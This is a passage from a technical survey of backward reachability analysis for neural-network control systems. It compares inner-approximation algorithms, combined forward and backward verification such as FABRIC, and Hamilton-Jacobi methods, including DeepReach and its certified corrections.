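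**SHARP** shrinks the outer box toward its centre, with a separate factor for each coordinate. It uses a line search to find the factors that give the largest volume, which can take many forward analyses because each trial needs one. The result always has the same centre as the outer box, so SHARP finds nothing if that centre lies outside the exact set. In the running example, the outer box [0.346, 1.25] has its centre at 0.798, just inside the exact set [0.75, 1.25]. The best interval around that centre is [0.75, 0.846], which covers only a fifth of the exact set.

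**CRISP** spreads samples evenly over the outer box and keeps those that certainly reach the target. It then takes the largest box inside the convex hull of these samples as its candidate and checks it with a forward analysis. In the running example, enough samples would give a candidate close to the full interval [0.75, 1.25]. If the set has a hole, the candidate can fail the check because the convex hull covers the hole.

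Inside the outer box, CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains none of the failed samples, so it can avoid a hole. Each failed sample has to lie beyond at least one side of this box, and CLEAN uses binary variables to choose the side. The number of binary variables grows with both the number of failed samples and the number of state variables.

If a CRISP or CLEAN candidate fails the forward check, it becomes the new outer box and the search starts again inside it. After a set number of failures, the algorithm returns an empty set. CLEAN's candidates extend as far as the failed samples allow, so they can easily include unsampled states that miss the target. CRISP's candidates stay among the successful samples, which is safer when the true set is convex.

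To keep the optimization simple, CRISP and CLEAN maximize the sum of the box's half-widths instead of its volume. This can favour long, thin boxes. In two dimensions, a box with half-widths 2 and 0.1 has a larger sum than a box with half-widths 1 and 1 (2.1 versus 2), but a smaller area (0.8 versus 4).

### The 2026 comparison

Akinwande and colleagues ran the three algorithms and BURNS on the TORA, Unicycle and Attitude systems, working back five symbolic steps from each goal. They implemented BURNS themselves from its published description. The table gives the volume of each inner set in units of 0.0001, with the run time in brackets.

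| System and controller | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 6.35 (33 s) | 0.185 (7 s) | 3.82 (9 s) | 0.024 (7 s) |
| TORA, medium | 6.35 (33 s) | 0.185 (7 s) | 3.82 (9 s) | 0.024 (7 s) |
| TORA, large | 4.70 (66 s) | 0.766 (11 s) | 3.84 (14 s) | 0.024 (10 s) |
| Unicycle, small | none (606 s) | 58.8 (158 s) | 194 (137 s) | 167 (50 s) |
| Unicycle, medium | none (1,524 s) | 58.9 (126 s) | 343 (117 s) | 147 (36 s) |
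| Unicycle, large | none (1,001 s) | 58.5 (219 s) | 85.9 (191 s) | 161 (73 s) |
| Attitude, small | none (558 s) | 1.31 (18,041 s) | 6.86 (5,297 s) | 4.05 (13,828 s) |
| Attitude, medium | failed | 1.31 (18,528 s) | 6.68 (5,724 s) | 4.47 (14,280 s) |
| Attitude, large | failed | 1.31 (17,834 s) | 6.83 (5,401 s) | 4.05 (13,455 s) |

On TORA, BURNS found the largest sets. The paper describes them as nearly twice as large as the best alternative, but by its figures they were 1.7 times as large for the small and medium controllers and 1.2 times as large for the large one. CRISP took about a quarter as long as BURNS.

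On Unicycle, BURNS ran to completion, but every set had zero volume. Loose bounds on the plant could cause this, as with the sample at 0.795 in the sine example. On Attitude, BURNS had difficulty finding any state that reaches the goal, even with up to 50 million samples. In six dimensions, that many samples correspond to a grid with only about 19 values per coordinate. CRISP and CLEAN sample from the outer box, a much smaller region, so such states are easier to find.

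BURNS could sample from an outer box too, since its soundness doesn't depend on how the analyst finds the central state. The comparison may also understate its coverage. Akinwande and colleagues report the best of ten attempts, and if each attempt produced one box, they left out the union of boxes, which covered most of the true set in the original experiment. The results show that BURNS as published has trouble with these larger systems, but its central optimization problem may not be the cause.

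Among the other three algorithms, CRISP found the largest box in eight of the nine cases. CLEAN found the largest in the ninth, the large Unicycle controller, and was the fastest on all three Unicycle controllers, but its TORA boxes were about 160 times smaller than CRISP's. SHARP always returned a box, but never the largest.

The volumes look tiny partly because of the number of dimensions. A six-dimensional cube with the same volume as CRISP's first Attitude box would have sides of about 0.3. As with the outer boxes, the paper gives no true volumes for comparison. Inner sets can also take much longer to compute. On Attitude, CRISP needed about an hour and a half per controller, whereas DRIPY's refined outer boxes took 10 to 20 minutes.

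### Shrinking the target

Another way to obtain an inner set is to simplify the plant and shrink the target to allow for the resulting error. Zhang, Winn and colleagues do this in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*. They represent sets as constrained zonotopes, which are hybrid zonotopes without the binary generators. They write the controller's graph as a union of these sets, one for each on/off pattern that occurs.

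One method for computing an inner approximation one step back starts by computing an outer approximation and drawing a box around it. The method linearizes the plant at the centre of the box and uses the plant's second derivatives to bound the linearization error over the box. It then removes from the target every point that an error of this size could push outside. Any state in the box that the linearized plant takes into the remaining part also reaches the original target under the real plant.

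For the sine example, the outer set is [0.750, 1.518]. Linearizing the sine at the centre, 1.134, gives an error of at most 0.074 over this interval. Shrinking the target by this error, from [1, 2] to [1.074, 1.926], gives the inner set [0.806, 1.405]. BURNS could compute the larger inner set [0.800, 1.500] because OVERT's bounds follow the curve, whereas this method applies the worst-case error everywhere. Halving the width of the outer set would reduce the error bound to about a quarter, so a tighter outer set also improves the inner one.

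The number of constrained zonotopes can grow quickly with each step, so Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only a well-spread selection of them. This is sound because any part of an inner set is still an inner set, whereas dropping part of an outer set could leave out states that lead to a collision.

Their plant has a free control input u in addition to the network's output:

x⁺ = f(x) + B_π π(x) + Bu

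The inner set therefore contains states from which *some* sequence of corrections u leads to the goal despite the linearization error, but the network may not reach the goal without those corrections. To prove that it does, the analyst has to fix u at zero, and the result is then an inner approximation of the backprojection set.

The paper's example is a Dubins car, a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It advances 0.1 per step, and the network that steers it has two hidden layers of five neurons each. In a ten-step test, the car missed the target when the network steered alone and reached it with the computed corrections. The published starting position must be a misprint, because it is about 1.9 from the target and the car can travel at most 1 in ten steps. In a separate three-step test, every simulated run that started in the inner set reached the target with the corrections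 computed for it.

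## Combining forward and backward analysis

In either direction, the approximation error and the solver's workload tend to grow with the number of steps. An analyst can shorten both analyses by running forward from the initial set for some of the steps and backward from the target for the rest, then comparing the two sets at the time step where the analyses meet. Alternatively, the sets computed in one direction can shrink the region over which the analysis in the other direction has to relax the network and the plant.

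Researchers combined forward and backward analysis before they applied backward reachability to neural network control systems. *Recursive and Backward Reasoning in the Verification on Hybrid Systems* cites a 2006 paper in which Frehse, Krogh and Rutenbar verified oscillator circuits by forward/backward abstraction refinement.

### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC, the strategy of Akinwande and colleagues, splits a horizon of N steps into m forward steps and b backward steps, with m + b = N. Let I₀ = I, and let I₁, …, I_m be outer approximations of the states that the system can occupy after 1 to m steps. Let P̄₀ = T, and let P̄₁, …, P̄_b be outer approximations of the backprojection sets of the unsafe set T. The system avoids T for all N steps if

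- I_t misses T for every t from 0 to m, and
- I_m misses every one of P̄₀, …, P̄_b.

To see why, suppose some trajectory enters T at step t. If t ≤ m, its state at step t lies in both I_t and T, which the first condition rules out. If t > m, its state at step m is t − m steps away from T, so it lies in both I_m and P̄ₜ₋ₘ, which the second condition rules out.

The second condition isn't enough by itself. If the running example starts in [0.8, 0.81], it passes through the unsafe set at steps 1 and 2, but after three steps it occupies [2.9, 2.98], which misses both T = [1, 2] and P₁ = [0.75, 1.25].

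Proving arrival at a goal uses L_b, an inner approximation of the set of states that reach the goal in b = N − m steps. If I_m lies inside L_b, every trajectory reaches the goal at step N, because I_m contains every trajectory's state at step m. With disturbances, the outer sets must contain the may-reachable sets, and L_b must lie within the must-reachable set.

The same group proposed this split in January 2026, under the name FaBRe, in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*. That short paper has no experiments. Its avoidance check requires the forward and backward sets to be disjoint at every time step, but does not separately require the forward sets to avoid the unsafe set.

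Splitting also relaxes a requirement on the operating region. A purely backward proof requires the region to contain the whole trajectory, including its start. After a split, the backward sets only have to cover the trajectory from step m onward. The published Unicycle setup starts the car at a speed outside the operating region, but the combined check is still valid if the car has slowed down enough to be inside the region by step m and stays there afterwards.

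### FABRIC against forward analysis alone

Akinwande and colleagues tested FABRIC on the same three systems as before. Its forward analysis uses their earlier method with polyhedral enclosures, and its backward analysis uses DRIPY for the outer sets and CRISP for the inner ones.

- TORA has a horizon of 20 steps, split 15 + 5.
- Unicycle has a horizon of 50 steps, split 47 + 3.
- Attitude has a horizon of 10 steps, split 8 + 2.

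The baseline is the same forward method run over the whole horizon. The table gives times in seconds, and its last column adds the two FABRIC runs.

| System and controller | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 2.0 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 17.3 |
| TORA, medium | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| TORA, large | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
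| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 573 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 12,366 |
| Attitude, medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

For individual properties, FABRIC was 4 to 8 times faster on Unicycle and 3 to 5 times slower on TORA. On Attitude, it was about 1.7 times faster for avoidance but 1.2 to 1.5 times slower for arrival.

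These ratios overstate FABRIC's performance when an engineer wants both properties. Forward sets depend only on where the system starts, so one run serves for every target. The analyst uses outer approximations of these sets to check that they all miss the obstacle and that the last one lies inside the goal. Backward sets depend on the target, so the analyst needs one run to compute an outer approximation for the obstacle and another to compute an inner approximation for the goal.

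Adding the times of the two runs reduces FABRIC's advantage on Unicycle to a factor of 2.2 to 3.7. On Attitude, FABRIC becomes 1.8 to 2.1 times slower than forward analysis, and on TORA about 8 times slower. The sum somewhat overstates FABRIC's time, because both runs start with the same forward steps, which an engineer could compute once. For the small Unicycle controller, checking both properties would therefore take between 292 and 573 seconds. On Attitude and TORA, FABRIC would still be slower than forward analysis if the runs shared these steps, because the reach check alone takes longer than the whole forward analysis.

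The TORA reach check also has a problem with its goal, which as published requires the first coordinate to lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The network can influence the cart's position only through a term no larger than 0.1, and a calculation over the 20 steps puts that coordinate between about −1.2 and −0.7 whatever the network does. The goal is probably missing a minus sign. If it is correct as published, the system never reaches it, and no sound method could have proved that it does. The run times still indicate how much computation the check requires.

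### Does the speedup come from working backward?

Combining the two analyses may not help prove the arrival property. CRISP accepts a candidate inner set only after a forward analysis has shown that every state in it reaches the goal in b steps. If I_m lies inside that candidate, the same forward analysis from I_m should also end inside the goal, since a smaller starting set normally gives a smaller result. That run would prove the same property without an outer set, samples or a search for a box. The inner set is worth computing if the engineer expects to test many initial sets against one goal, but it adds unnecessary work for a single initial set.

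Yet the reach check on Unicycle was 4 to 8 times faster than forward analysis. The speedup more plausibly comes from how FABRIC divides the horizon. Its forward half has four runs of ten steps and one of seven, each with its own symbolic programs, which become much harder to solve as steps are added. If the baseline ended with a full ten-step run, stopping at step 47 removed the three slowest steps. A forward-only run that also stopped at step 47 would settle the matter, but Akinwande and colleagues do not report one.

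Cutting also reduces precision. If the forward analysis with a cut at step 47 fails to prove a property that the uncut analysis proves, the cut has not helped the analyst.

The avoidance result is better evidence for the backward direction, because DRIPY's outer sets don't come from a forward check and can exclude states that a forward box would wrongly connect to the obstacle. On Attitude, where the two properties share a forward half, avoidance became faster and arrival slower. For the small controller, the two FABRIC runs differ by 4,364 seconds, which is roughly the extra time needed to compute an inner set rather than an outer one. This is more than 60% of the forward-only time, for only two backward steps.

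### Using one direction to restrict the other

A trajectory that starts in I and enters the unsafe set at step N must be in the forward set I_t at each earlier step t. It must also be in P̄_{N−t}, because it is N − t steps from the unsafe set. Only states in both sets matter to the safety check, so the analyst can relax the network over their intersection, which may be much smaller than either set. The tighter bounds then give smaller sets, and the analyst can repeat the process in both directions. If any intersection becomes empty, no trajectory from I enters the unsafe set at step N.

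A one-step example shows the effect. Take the controller π(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) again, with a plant whose next state is the control input, x⁺ = u. The system starts in [−1, 2] and the unsafe set is [1.5, 2]. The controller's output never exceeds 1, so the system is safe. CROWN's upper bound over [−1, 2] is (2x + 2)/3, which reaches 2 at x = 2, so a forward pass fails to prove safety. A backward pass with the same bound rules out every state below x = 1.25. Over the remaining interval [1.25, 2], both neurons are active, the bounds are exact and the next state is always 1. A second forward pass therefore proves safety.

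Here the initial set does the job that the operating region or the backreachable box did in earlier methods.

However, the restricted sets are less reusable. They leave out dangerous states that this initial set can't reach, so they are no longer outer approximations of the backprojection sets. If the initial set grows, the analyst has to compute them again. They also depend on the arrival time, because the analysis has to match a state in I_t with the set exactly N − t steps before the collision. Covering collisions at every step up to the horizon requires either a separate pass for each arrival time or a single, looser pass with the union of the backward sets.

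*Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems by Combining Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) develops a method of this type for linear plants. Akinwande and colleagues describe it as using both directions for domain refinement. FABRIC computes its forward and backward halves independently, and DRIPY starts from the whole operating region. For an avoidance check, DRIPY could validly start from I_m instead, which is usually far smaller. This would probably reduce the computation needed for the backward half, but that half would have to be redone for every new initial set.

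### Alternating inside one network

Albool and Shoukry apply the same idea layer by layer. A forward pass bounds the output of every neuron. A backward pass then uses the target to narrow these ranges, starting at the last hidden layer. Suppose the network's output is y = 2a − c, the forward pass found that a lies in [0, 3] and c in [0, 2], and the target is y ≥ 5. Since c is at least 0, a must be at least 2.5. Since a is at most 3, c can be at most 1.

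The algorithm next finds which inputs to each neuron give outputs in the narrowed range. If the neuron's activation is monotone there, the algorithm finds the ends of the input interval by bisection. It keeps the outer end of each final bracket, so the interval may be too wide but never too narrow. If it cannot certify that the activation is monotone, it keeps the neuron's old range. The narrowing continues back to the network's inputs, and a new forward pass starts from the smaller ranges. Albool and Shoukry prove that this never removes an input that the network maps into the target. If a range becomes empty, the piece of input space being examined contains no such input, so the algorithm discards it.

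When the analyst merges several time steps into one network, as in the HalfCheetah model, these passes run through time as well.

Hybrid zonotopes allow a more symmetrical combination. Zhang and Xu use them to construct a set of state pairs for recurrent networks. Restricting the starting states in this set to I gives the forward set, and restricting the later states to T gives the backward set. Imposing both restrictions leaves only the violations. In the running example with I = [0.6, 0.7], T = [1, 2] and two steps, these are the pairs (x, 4x − 1.5) with x between 0.625 and 0.7. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, also compute sets in both directions from hybrid zonotopes, after simplifying the network to save time.

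With an exact representation, the order of the restrictions affects only the amount of computation, and restricting to I before encoding the network requires less.

### Choosing the split

Akinwande and colleagues choose the split between forward and backward steps by hand, always making at least three quarters of them forward, and leave optimizing it to future work. They expect backward steps to take more computation because the backward problem contains the forward one. Both programs use the same constraints for the plant and the network, but the backward program usually applies them over a much larger region, and refinement and inner sets add more computation.

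In measurements on TORA with the small controller, 20 forward steps took 2.0 seconds, while DRIPY's five refined backward steps took 5.2 seconds, about ten times as long per step. On Unicycle with the small controller, five backward steps took 1,898 seconds, longer than the entire 50-step forward analysis, so running 45 steps forward and 5 backward would have been slower than running all 50 forward.

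On Attitude the relation is reversed. With the small controller, ten forward steps took 6,980 seconds and five refined backward steps took 1,166, so a backward step took about a third as long as a forward step on average. This ratio is rough because the two experiments used different solver time limits, but it suggests that an even split between forward and backward steps could save time on avoidance for Attitude. The three-quarters rule excluded that split from the tests.

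The two sets also have to stay apart. The obstacle in the Attitude benchmark has a volume of about 0.0004, and DRIPY's box five steps back has a volume of 125, so its sides are about eight times as long as the obstacle's on average. Some of that growth may be real and some of it error, but a larger box is more likely to touch the forward set.

The rotating plant from the section on linear programs shows how set sizes enter the choice. Each 45-degree step, in either direction, makes the sides of an enclosing box √2 times as long. Suppose the initial set is a square with half-width r, the target is a square with half-width s, and the question is whether the system can be in the target after eight steps. The boxes at the meeting point are disjoint if their centres are further apart, in at least one coordinate, than

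r · 2^(m/2) + s · 2^(b/2)

For r = s = 1, analysis in one direction requires a distance of more than 17, whereas 4 steps forward and 4 backward require a distance of 8. In this example, the smaller set should be propagated for more steps. If the initial set is ten times smaller than the target, the best split is 7 steps forward and 1 backward, although purely forward analysis is almost as good (2.6 compared with 2.5).

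A real system won't have the same growth rate in both directions, and the analyst usually doesn't know the rates in advance. *TTT* (2024) automates a related choice, how many time steps to analyse together, for forward analysis within a given computing budget. Its method reached the same error 20% to 70% faster than earlier hand-tuned settings. According to the paper, the method should also extend to backward sets and inner approximations.

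The analyst doesn't have to fix the split before the analysis begins, because the forward and backward sets already computed remain valid when another step is added at either end. A program could measure how long the last step in each direction took and how much the set grew, extend the side that looks easier to extend, and stop once the two sides together cover the horizon.

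## Hamilton-Jacobi reachable tubes and their neural approximations

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability aims to find the states from which even the best possible control cannot keep the system out of the unsafe set under the worst-case disturbance. For two aircraft, these are the positions from which a pursuer can force a collision whatever the other pilot does. The analysis does not start with a particular controller.

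The plant evolves in continuous time as ẋ = f(x, u, d), where the control input u stays within its limits and the disturbance d comes from a known set. Entering the unsafe set at any time up to the horizon counts as a failure, so the dangerous states form a tube, here called the unavoidable tube.

### The value function and its equation

The function ℓ(x) is zero or negative inside the unsafe set T and positive outside it. Analysts usually choose the signed distance to the boundary of T as ℓ. A trajectory enters T exactly when the lowest value of ℓ along it is zero or negative.

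The value function V(x, t) is this lowest value over the next t units of time, starting from x, when the control input is chosen to maximize it and the disturbance to minimize it. The disturbance may depend only on current and past control inputs. The unavoidable tube consists of the states with V(x, t) ≤ 0.

Let ∇V be the gradient of V with respect to the state. The Hamiltonian is the rate at which V changes as the state moves, if both inputs are optimal:

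H(x, ∇V) = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

The value function solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

min{ ℓ(x) − V, H(x, ∇V) − ∂V/∂t } = 0, with V(x, 0) = ℓ(x)

Neither term can be negative, and at least one is zero. V cannot exceed ℓ, because the starting state is part of the trajectory. If V equals ℓ, the system is at its most dangerous now. If V is smaller, the worst moment is still to come and the second term is zero, so V stays constant along the optimal trajectory as the remaining time decreases.

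V can have creases where two escape manoeuvres are equally good, and it has no gradient there. Several functions may satisfy the equation everywhere except on these creases. V, the value function, is the only one of them that is a viscosity solution.

The control input that attains the maximum in H is also a safety controller. As Bansal and Tomlin (2020) note in *DeepReach*, a system that starts outside the tube can use any control, provided it switches to this one at the tube's boundary. Engineers can therefore use V as a safety filter that overrides an ordinary controller only when necessary.

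### A one-dimensional example

Mitchell's moving point from the first section has dynamics ẋ = u − 2 with u between −1 and 1, so it moves left at a speed between 1 and 3. The unsafe set is [−1, 0], and its signed distance function is ℓ(x) = |x + 0.5| − 0.5.

The best control is the slowest speed, u = 1. A point that starts to the right of −0.5 gets deeper into danger until it reaches the middle of the unsafe set, and a point further left is already moving away. Hence

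- for x ≥ −0.5, V(x, t) = max(x − t, −0.5)
- for x < −0.5, V(x, t) = ℓ(x) = −x − 1.

Where V = x − t, the gradient is 1, so H = max(u − 2) = −1. The time derivative is also −1, and the second term of the equation is zero, as required. V is zero or negative on [−1, t], which is the unavoidable tube. If a disturbance can change the velocity by up to 0.5 in either direction, the worst case is a push to the left, which raises the lowest speed to 1.5 and expands the tube to [−1, 1.5t].

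### Inserting a fixed network

With a fixed controller π, there is no control input left to optimize. The Hamiltonian becomes

H(x, ∇V) = min over d of ∇V · f(x, π(x), d)

and the tube becomes the backprojection tube of that controller. Kuwajerwala and Chen (2020) demonstrated this kind of change with a grid solver for a simple car. They replaced the line of code that selects the optimal steering with a fixed instruction to drive straight, and the reachable set changed completely.

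Suppose a ReLU network controls the point on the line:

π(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2)

Its output falls from 1 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 2, so between these positions the velocity is −1 − x. A point starting at x in this range reaches the unsafe set after time ln(1 + x). The backprojection tube is therefore [−1, eᵗ − 1] for t up to about 1.1.

Replacing the maximum over u with a minimum gives the backreachable tube, which contains every state from which some control input leads into the unsafe set. Without a disturbance, the three tubes for t = 1 are:

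| Control input | Tube | Result for t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | Unavoidable | [−1, 1] |
| Chosen by the network | Backprojection | [−1, 1.72] |
| Worst possible | Backreachable | [−1, 3] |

The tubes are nested in this order whenever the network respects the control limits, because its performance lies between that of the best and worst controls those limits allow.

The difference matters when a safety check fails. From x = 0.8, no controller can keep the point out of the unsafe set for one time unit, so retraining the network would not help. From x = 1.5, the network drives the point into the unsafe set, but a controller that moved it more slowly would not. An outer approximation of the unavoidable tube therefore cannot prove that a particular network is safe, but an inner approximation can prove that every network fails from certain states.

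Forward analysis cannot determine whether a safe control exists, but backward tubes always can. A state belongs to the forward tube if, under *every* control input, the system reaches it from at least one state in the initial set. Mitchell shows that this tube can miss the unsafe set even when no input keeps the system safe, because an input that avoids one unsafe state may lead to another. It can also overlap the unsafe set when every starting state has a safe input, because different starting states may need different inputs.

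The equation with π inserted assumes the network reacts continuously. If a digital controller holds its input between samples, the state has to include the held input and the sampling clock.

### Solving the equation on a grid

A grid solver stores V at regularly spaced states. It starts with V = ℓ, estimates the gradient from neighbouring points and repeatedly applies

V ← min( ℓ, V + Δt · H )

In the one-dimensional example, a first step of Δt = 0.1 lowers the value at x = 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.4, which agrees with x − t.

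The time and memory required grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 points per coordinate, three variables need about a million grid points. With six variables, storing one number at each point takes roughly four terabytes. Using a fixed network as the controller simplifies the calculation at each point but does not reduce the number of points.

Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at five state variables. They mention an attempt at seven with a very coarse grid, but numerical errors built up quickly. Jang and Xiao (2026) give a limit of six in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*.

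A grid solution is also not a proof. As Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, numerical errors arise where the value function is not differentiable, and it is hard to predict how fine the grid must be.

### DeepReach

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network V_θ that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of the value. Nobody has the correct values for a large system, so Bansal and Tomlin train the network on the equation itself. At randomly chosen states and times, the loss is

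|V_θ(x, 0) − ℓ(x)| + λ · |min{ ℓ(x) − V_θ, H(x, ∇V_θ) − ∂V_θ/∂t }|

where the first part applies only to samples at t = 0 and λ sets the relative weight of the second. The second part is the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation. The first part is necessary because a constant below the minimum of ℓ also has a residual of zero.

The residual depends on the network's derivatives, which are piecewise constant in a ReLU network. DeepReach therefore uses sine activations, in three layers of 512 neurons. Replacing sine with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid made the mean squared error about ten times larger. Training begins at t = 0, where the values are known, and gradually extends to longer times so that the solution builds on those values.

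Bansal and Tomlin tested the method on four problems:

| Problem | State variables | Training time (hours) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of one aircraft by another, relative coordinates | 3 | 16 | 0.00019 |
| The same pursuit, separate coordinates | 6 | 17 | 0.00021 |
| Two evaders and one pursuer | 9 | 20 | unknown |
| Two cars passing a stranded vehicle | 10 | 25 | unknown |

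In the three-variable problem, the learned tube misclassified 0.43% of the states by volume. Doubling the number of state variables from three to six barely changed the training time or the error, but the six-variable problem is the three-variable one in different coordinates, so its value function is no more complicated. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect their method to avoid exponential growth in general.

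The two larger problems have no reference solution. In the nine-variable problem, the learned tube contained states that analyzing each pair of vehicles separately would miss. In a simulation started from one of these states, the pursuer forced the two evaders to collide with each other.

DeepReach has since become a common tool. For example, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses it to compute the value function in a study of controllers that rely on camera images.

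### Why a small residual is not enough

The learned set contains the whole unavoidable tube only if V_θ ≤ 0 at every dangerous state, and it is an inner approximation only if V_θ > 0 at every safe state. A small average residual does not guarantee either condition.

Suppose a point approaches a wall two metres wide at 1 metre per second and can move sideways at up to the same speed. If it starts 0.7 metres from the middle of the wall, it can shift by only 0.7 metres before it reaches the wall, so it hits. If the analyst treats the left and right halves of the wall as two obstacles, the point can avoid the left half by moving right and the right half by moving left. The lower of the two value functions is therefore positive at this state, which wrongly marks it as safe.

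Yet this lower function has the correct values at t = 0 and satisfies the equation at almost every state. The main exception is a crease in front of the middle of the wall, where the two value functions are equal. Random samples practically never land exactly on it. A smooth network would round off the crease and have a large residual in a narrow band around it, but few samples would fall there. The pairwise analysis of three vehicles fails in the same way.

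Jang and Xiao prove that, when there is no disturbance, this error can only cause dangerous states to be classified as safe. Any Lipschitz function with the correct values at t = 0 and a residual of zero at almost every state lies at or above the true value function.

Real networks never reach a residual of zero, and the values they learn can be too high or too low. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trained DeepReach on the two pursuit problems and compared it with a reference solution. The learned value was at or below the reference value at 66% of states in the three-variable problem and at 47% in the six-variable one.

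### Correction by sampling

Simulation can expose errors in a learned value function without a reference solution. The learned value function defines a controller that maximizes the Hamiltonian. If the system crashes under this controller from a state with a positive learned value, the analyst cannot call that state safe.

Lin and Bansal (2022) turn this into a correction in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*. They look for a threshold δ such that the controller avoids the unsafe set from every state with V_θ > δ:

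1. Sample N states whose learned value is above the current threshold.
2. Simulate the system from each of them.
3. If any simulation crashes, raise δ to the highest learned value among the crashed states and return to step 1.
4. If none crashes, stop.

If the number of samples per round is at least

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

and the procedure stops in this way, then with probability at least 1 − β, no more than a fraction ε of the remaining set is unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 75,683 simulations per round.

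On a nine-variable problem in which three cars cooperate to avoid each other, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. In a million further simulations starting from the remaining set, the crash rate was 5 in a million. The correction can remove too much because it applies a single threshold everywhere, so one badly learned region raises the threshold for all the others. For a deliberately undertrained car model, Lin and Bansal grouped the states by predicted error and gave each group its own threshold, which made the recovered safe set 35% larger.

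One crashed sample can also force a large increase in δ. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some crashes. If k of N simulations crash, the unsafe fraction is at most ε with probability at least 1 − β, provided that

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

In the three-car problem, lowering the required safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the assured safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81. Retraining the value function on simulated outcomes also enlarged the safe set for a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones. At the 99.99% level, the original DeepReach solution yielded no safe set, while the retrained one yielded a safe set with a volume of 0.19.

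These percentages apply to a randomly sampled state. The few dangerous states could all lie where the vehicle usually starts, so the engineer should sample from realistic starting states, which the 2023 theorem allows. Neither paper covers worst-case disturbances, because each simulation has to use one particular disturbance.

The correction works with any value function and any controller. An engineer can therefore simulate a fixed network controller instead of the learned one to get a probabilistic statement about that network's backprojection tube.

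### Error bounds checked by a solver

Solanki and colleagues replace the samples with a proof. They use dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, to search for any state at which the network's error at t = 0 exceeds ε₁, or any state and time at which the residual exceeds ε₂. If no such point exists, then

|V_θ(x, t) − V(x, t)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂t

If ε is the right-hand side of this bound, the states with V_θ ≤ ε form an outer approximation of the tube, and those with V_θ ≤ −ε form an inner one. The bound must hold along the relevant trajectories, so they must stay in the region that the solver has checked.

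This check also handles creases. A smooth network that rounds off the crease in front of the wall has a large residual in a narrow band around the crease, and the solver has to check that band however thin it is.

If dReal finds a counterexample, Solanki and colleagues train the network further on samples near it and try again. The solver allows a small numerical tolerance, so a counterexample may be spurious, but a result that none exists is exact. They tested the method on a double integrator over one time unit:

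| Error bound ε | Solver time (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,367 | proved |
| 0.27 | 22 | counterexample |
| 0.27, after more training | 2,735 | proved |
| 0.243 | 5,537 | proved |
| 0.2187 | 237 | counterexample |

More training could not bring the loss below 0.2187, so 0.243 was the best bound. This bound is loose because the signed function is only −0.5 at the centre of the initial set. The example computes a forward reachable set, although the same theory covers backward tubes. The network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons, while DeepReach uses three layers of 512. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits network size in practice.

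### Pushing the error to the safe side

Avoiding an obstacle requires an error bound in only one direction. Suppose that at every state and time

V_θ ≤ ℓ and ∂V_θ/∂t ≤ H(x, ∇V_θ)

Without a disturbance, every state with a positive learned value is safe. As the system follows the learned controller, V_θ changes at the rate H − ∂V_θ/∂t, which is never negative, so V_θ stays positive. Since ℓ is at least as large as V_θ, it also stays positive, and the system never enters the unsafe set. Another theorem extends this result to systems with disturbances.

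The network's structure can guarantee the first condition. Singh, Feng and Bansal had already built in the exact boundary condition at t = 0, using a formula that Givens and colleagues reproduce:

V_θ(x, t) = ℓ(x) + t · N(x, t)

Here N is the output of an ordinary network. At t = 0 its contribution vanishes, so training no longer has to teach the network the initial values. Givens and colleagues change the formula to

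V_θ(x, t) = ℓ(x) − t · softplus(N(x, t))

where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is always positive. This keeps V_θ at or below ℓ whatever the network has learned.

Training has to achieve the second condition. ConDR's loss mainly penalizes states where H − ∂V_θ/∂t is smaller than a chosen margin ε. Other terms stop the network from classifying every state as unsafe, which would satisfy both conditions trivially. An exact solution with this margin would lie at most εt below the true value function. In the one-dimensional example, a margin of 0.02 would move the right end of the tube from 1 to 1.02 at t = 1.

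Givens and colleagues used the learned functions as safety filters. The collision rates below for the two pursuit problems come from simulations that began in states known to be safe, against a pursuer that always turned toward the other aircraft. In the larger problems, a collision may have been unavoidable from some of the starting states.

| State variables | Unsafe states called safe: DeepReach | ConDR | Collisions: no filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
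|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22% | 0.09% | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.23% | 0.06% | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 9 | unknown | unknown | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| 13 | unknown | unknown | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

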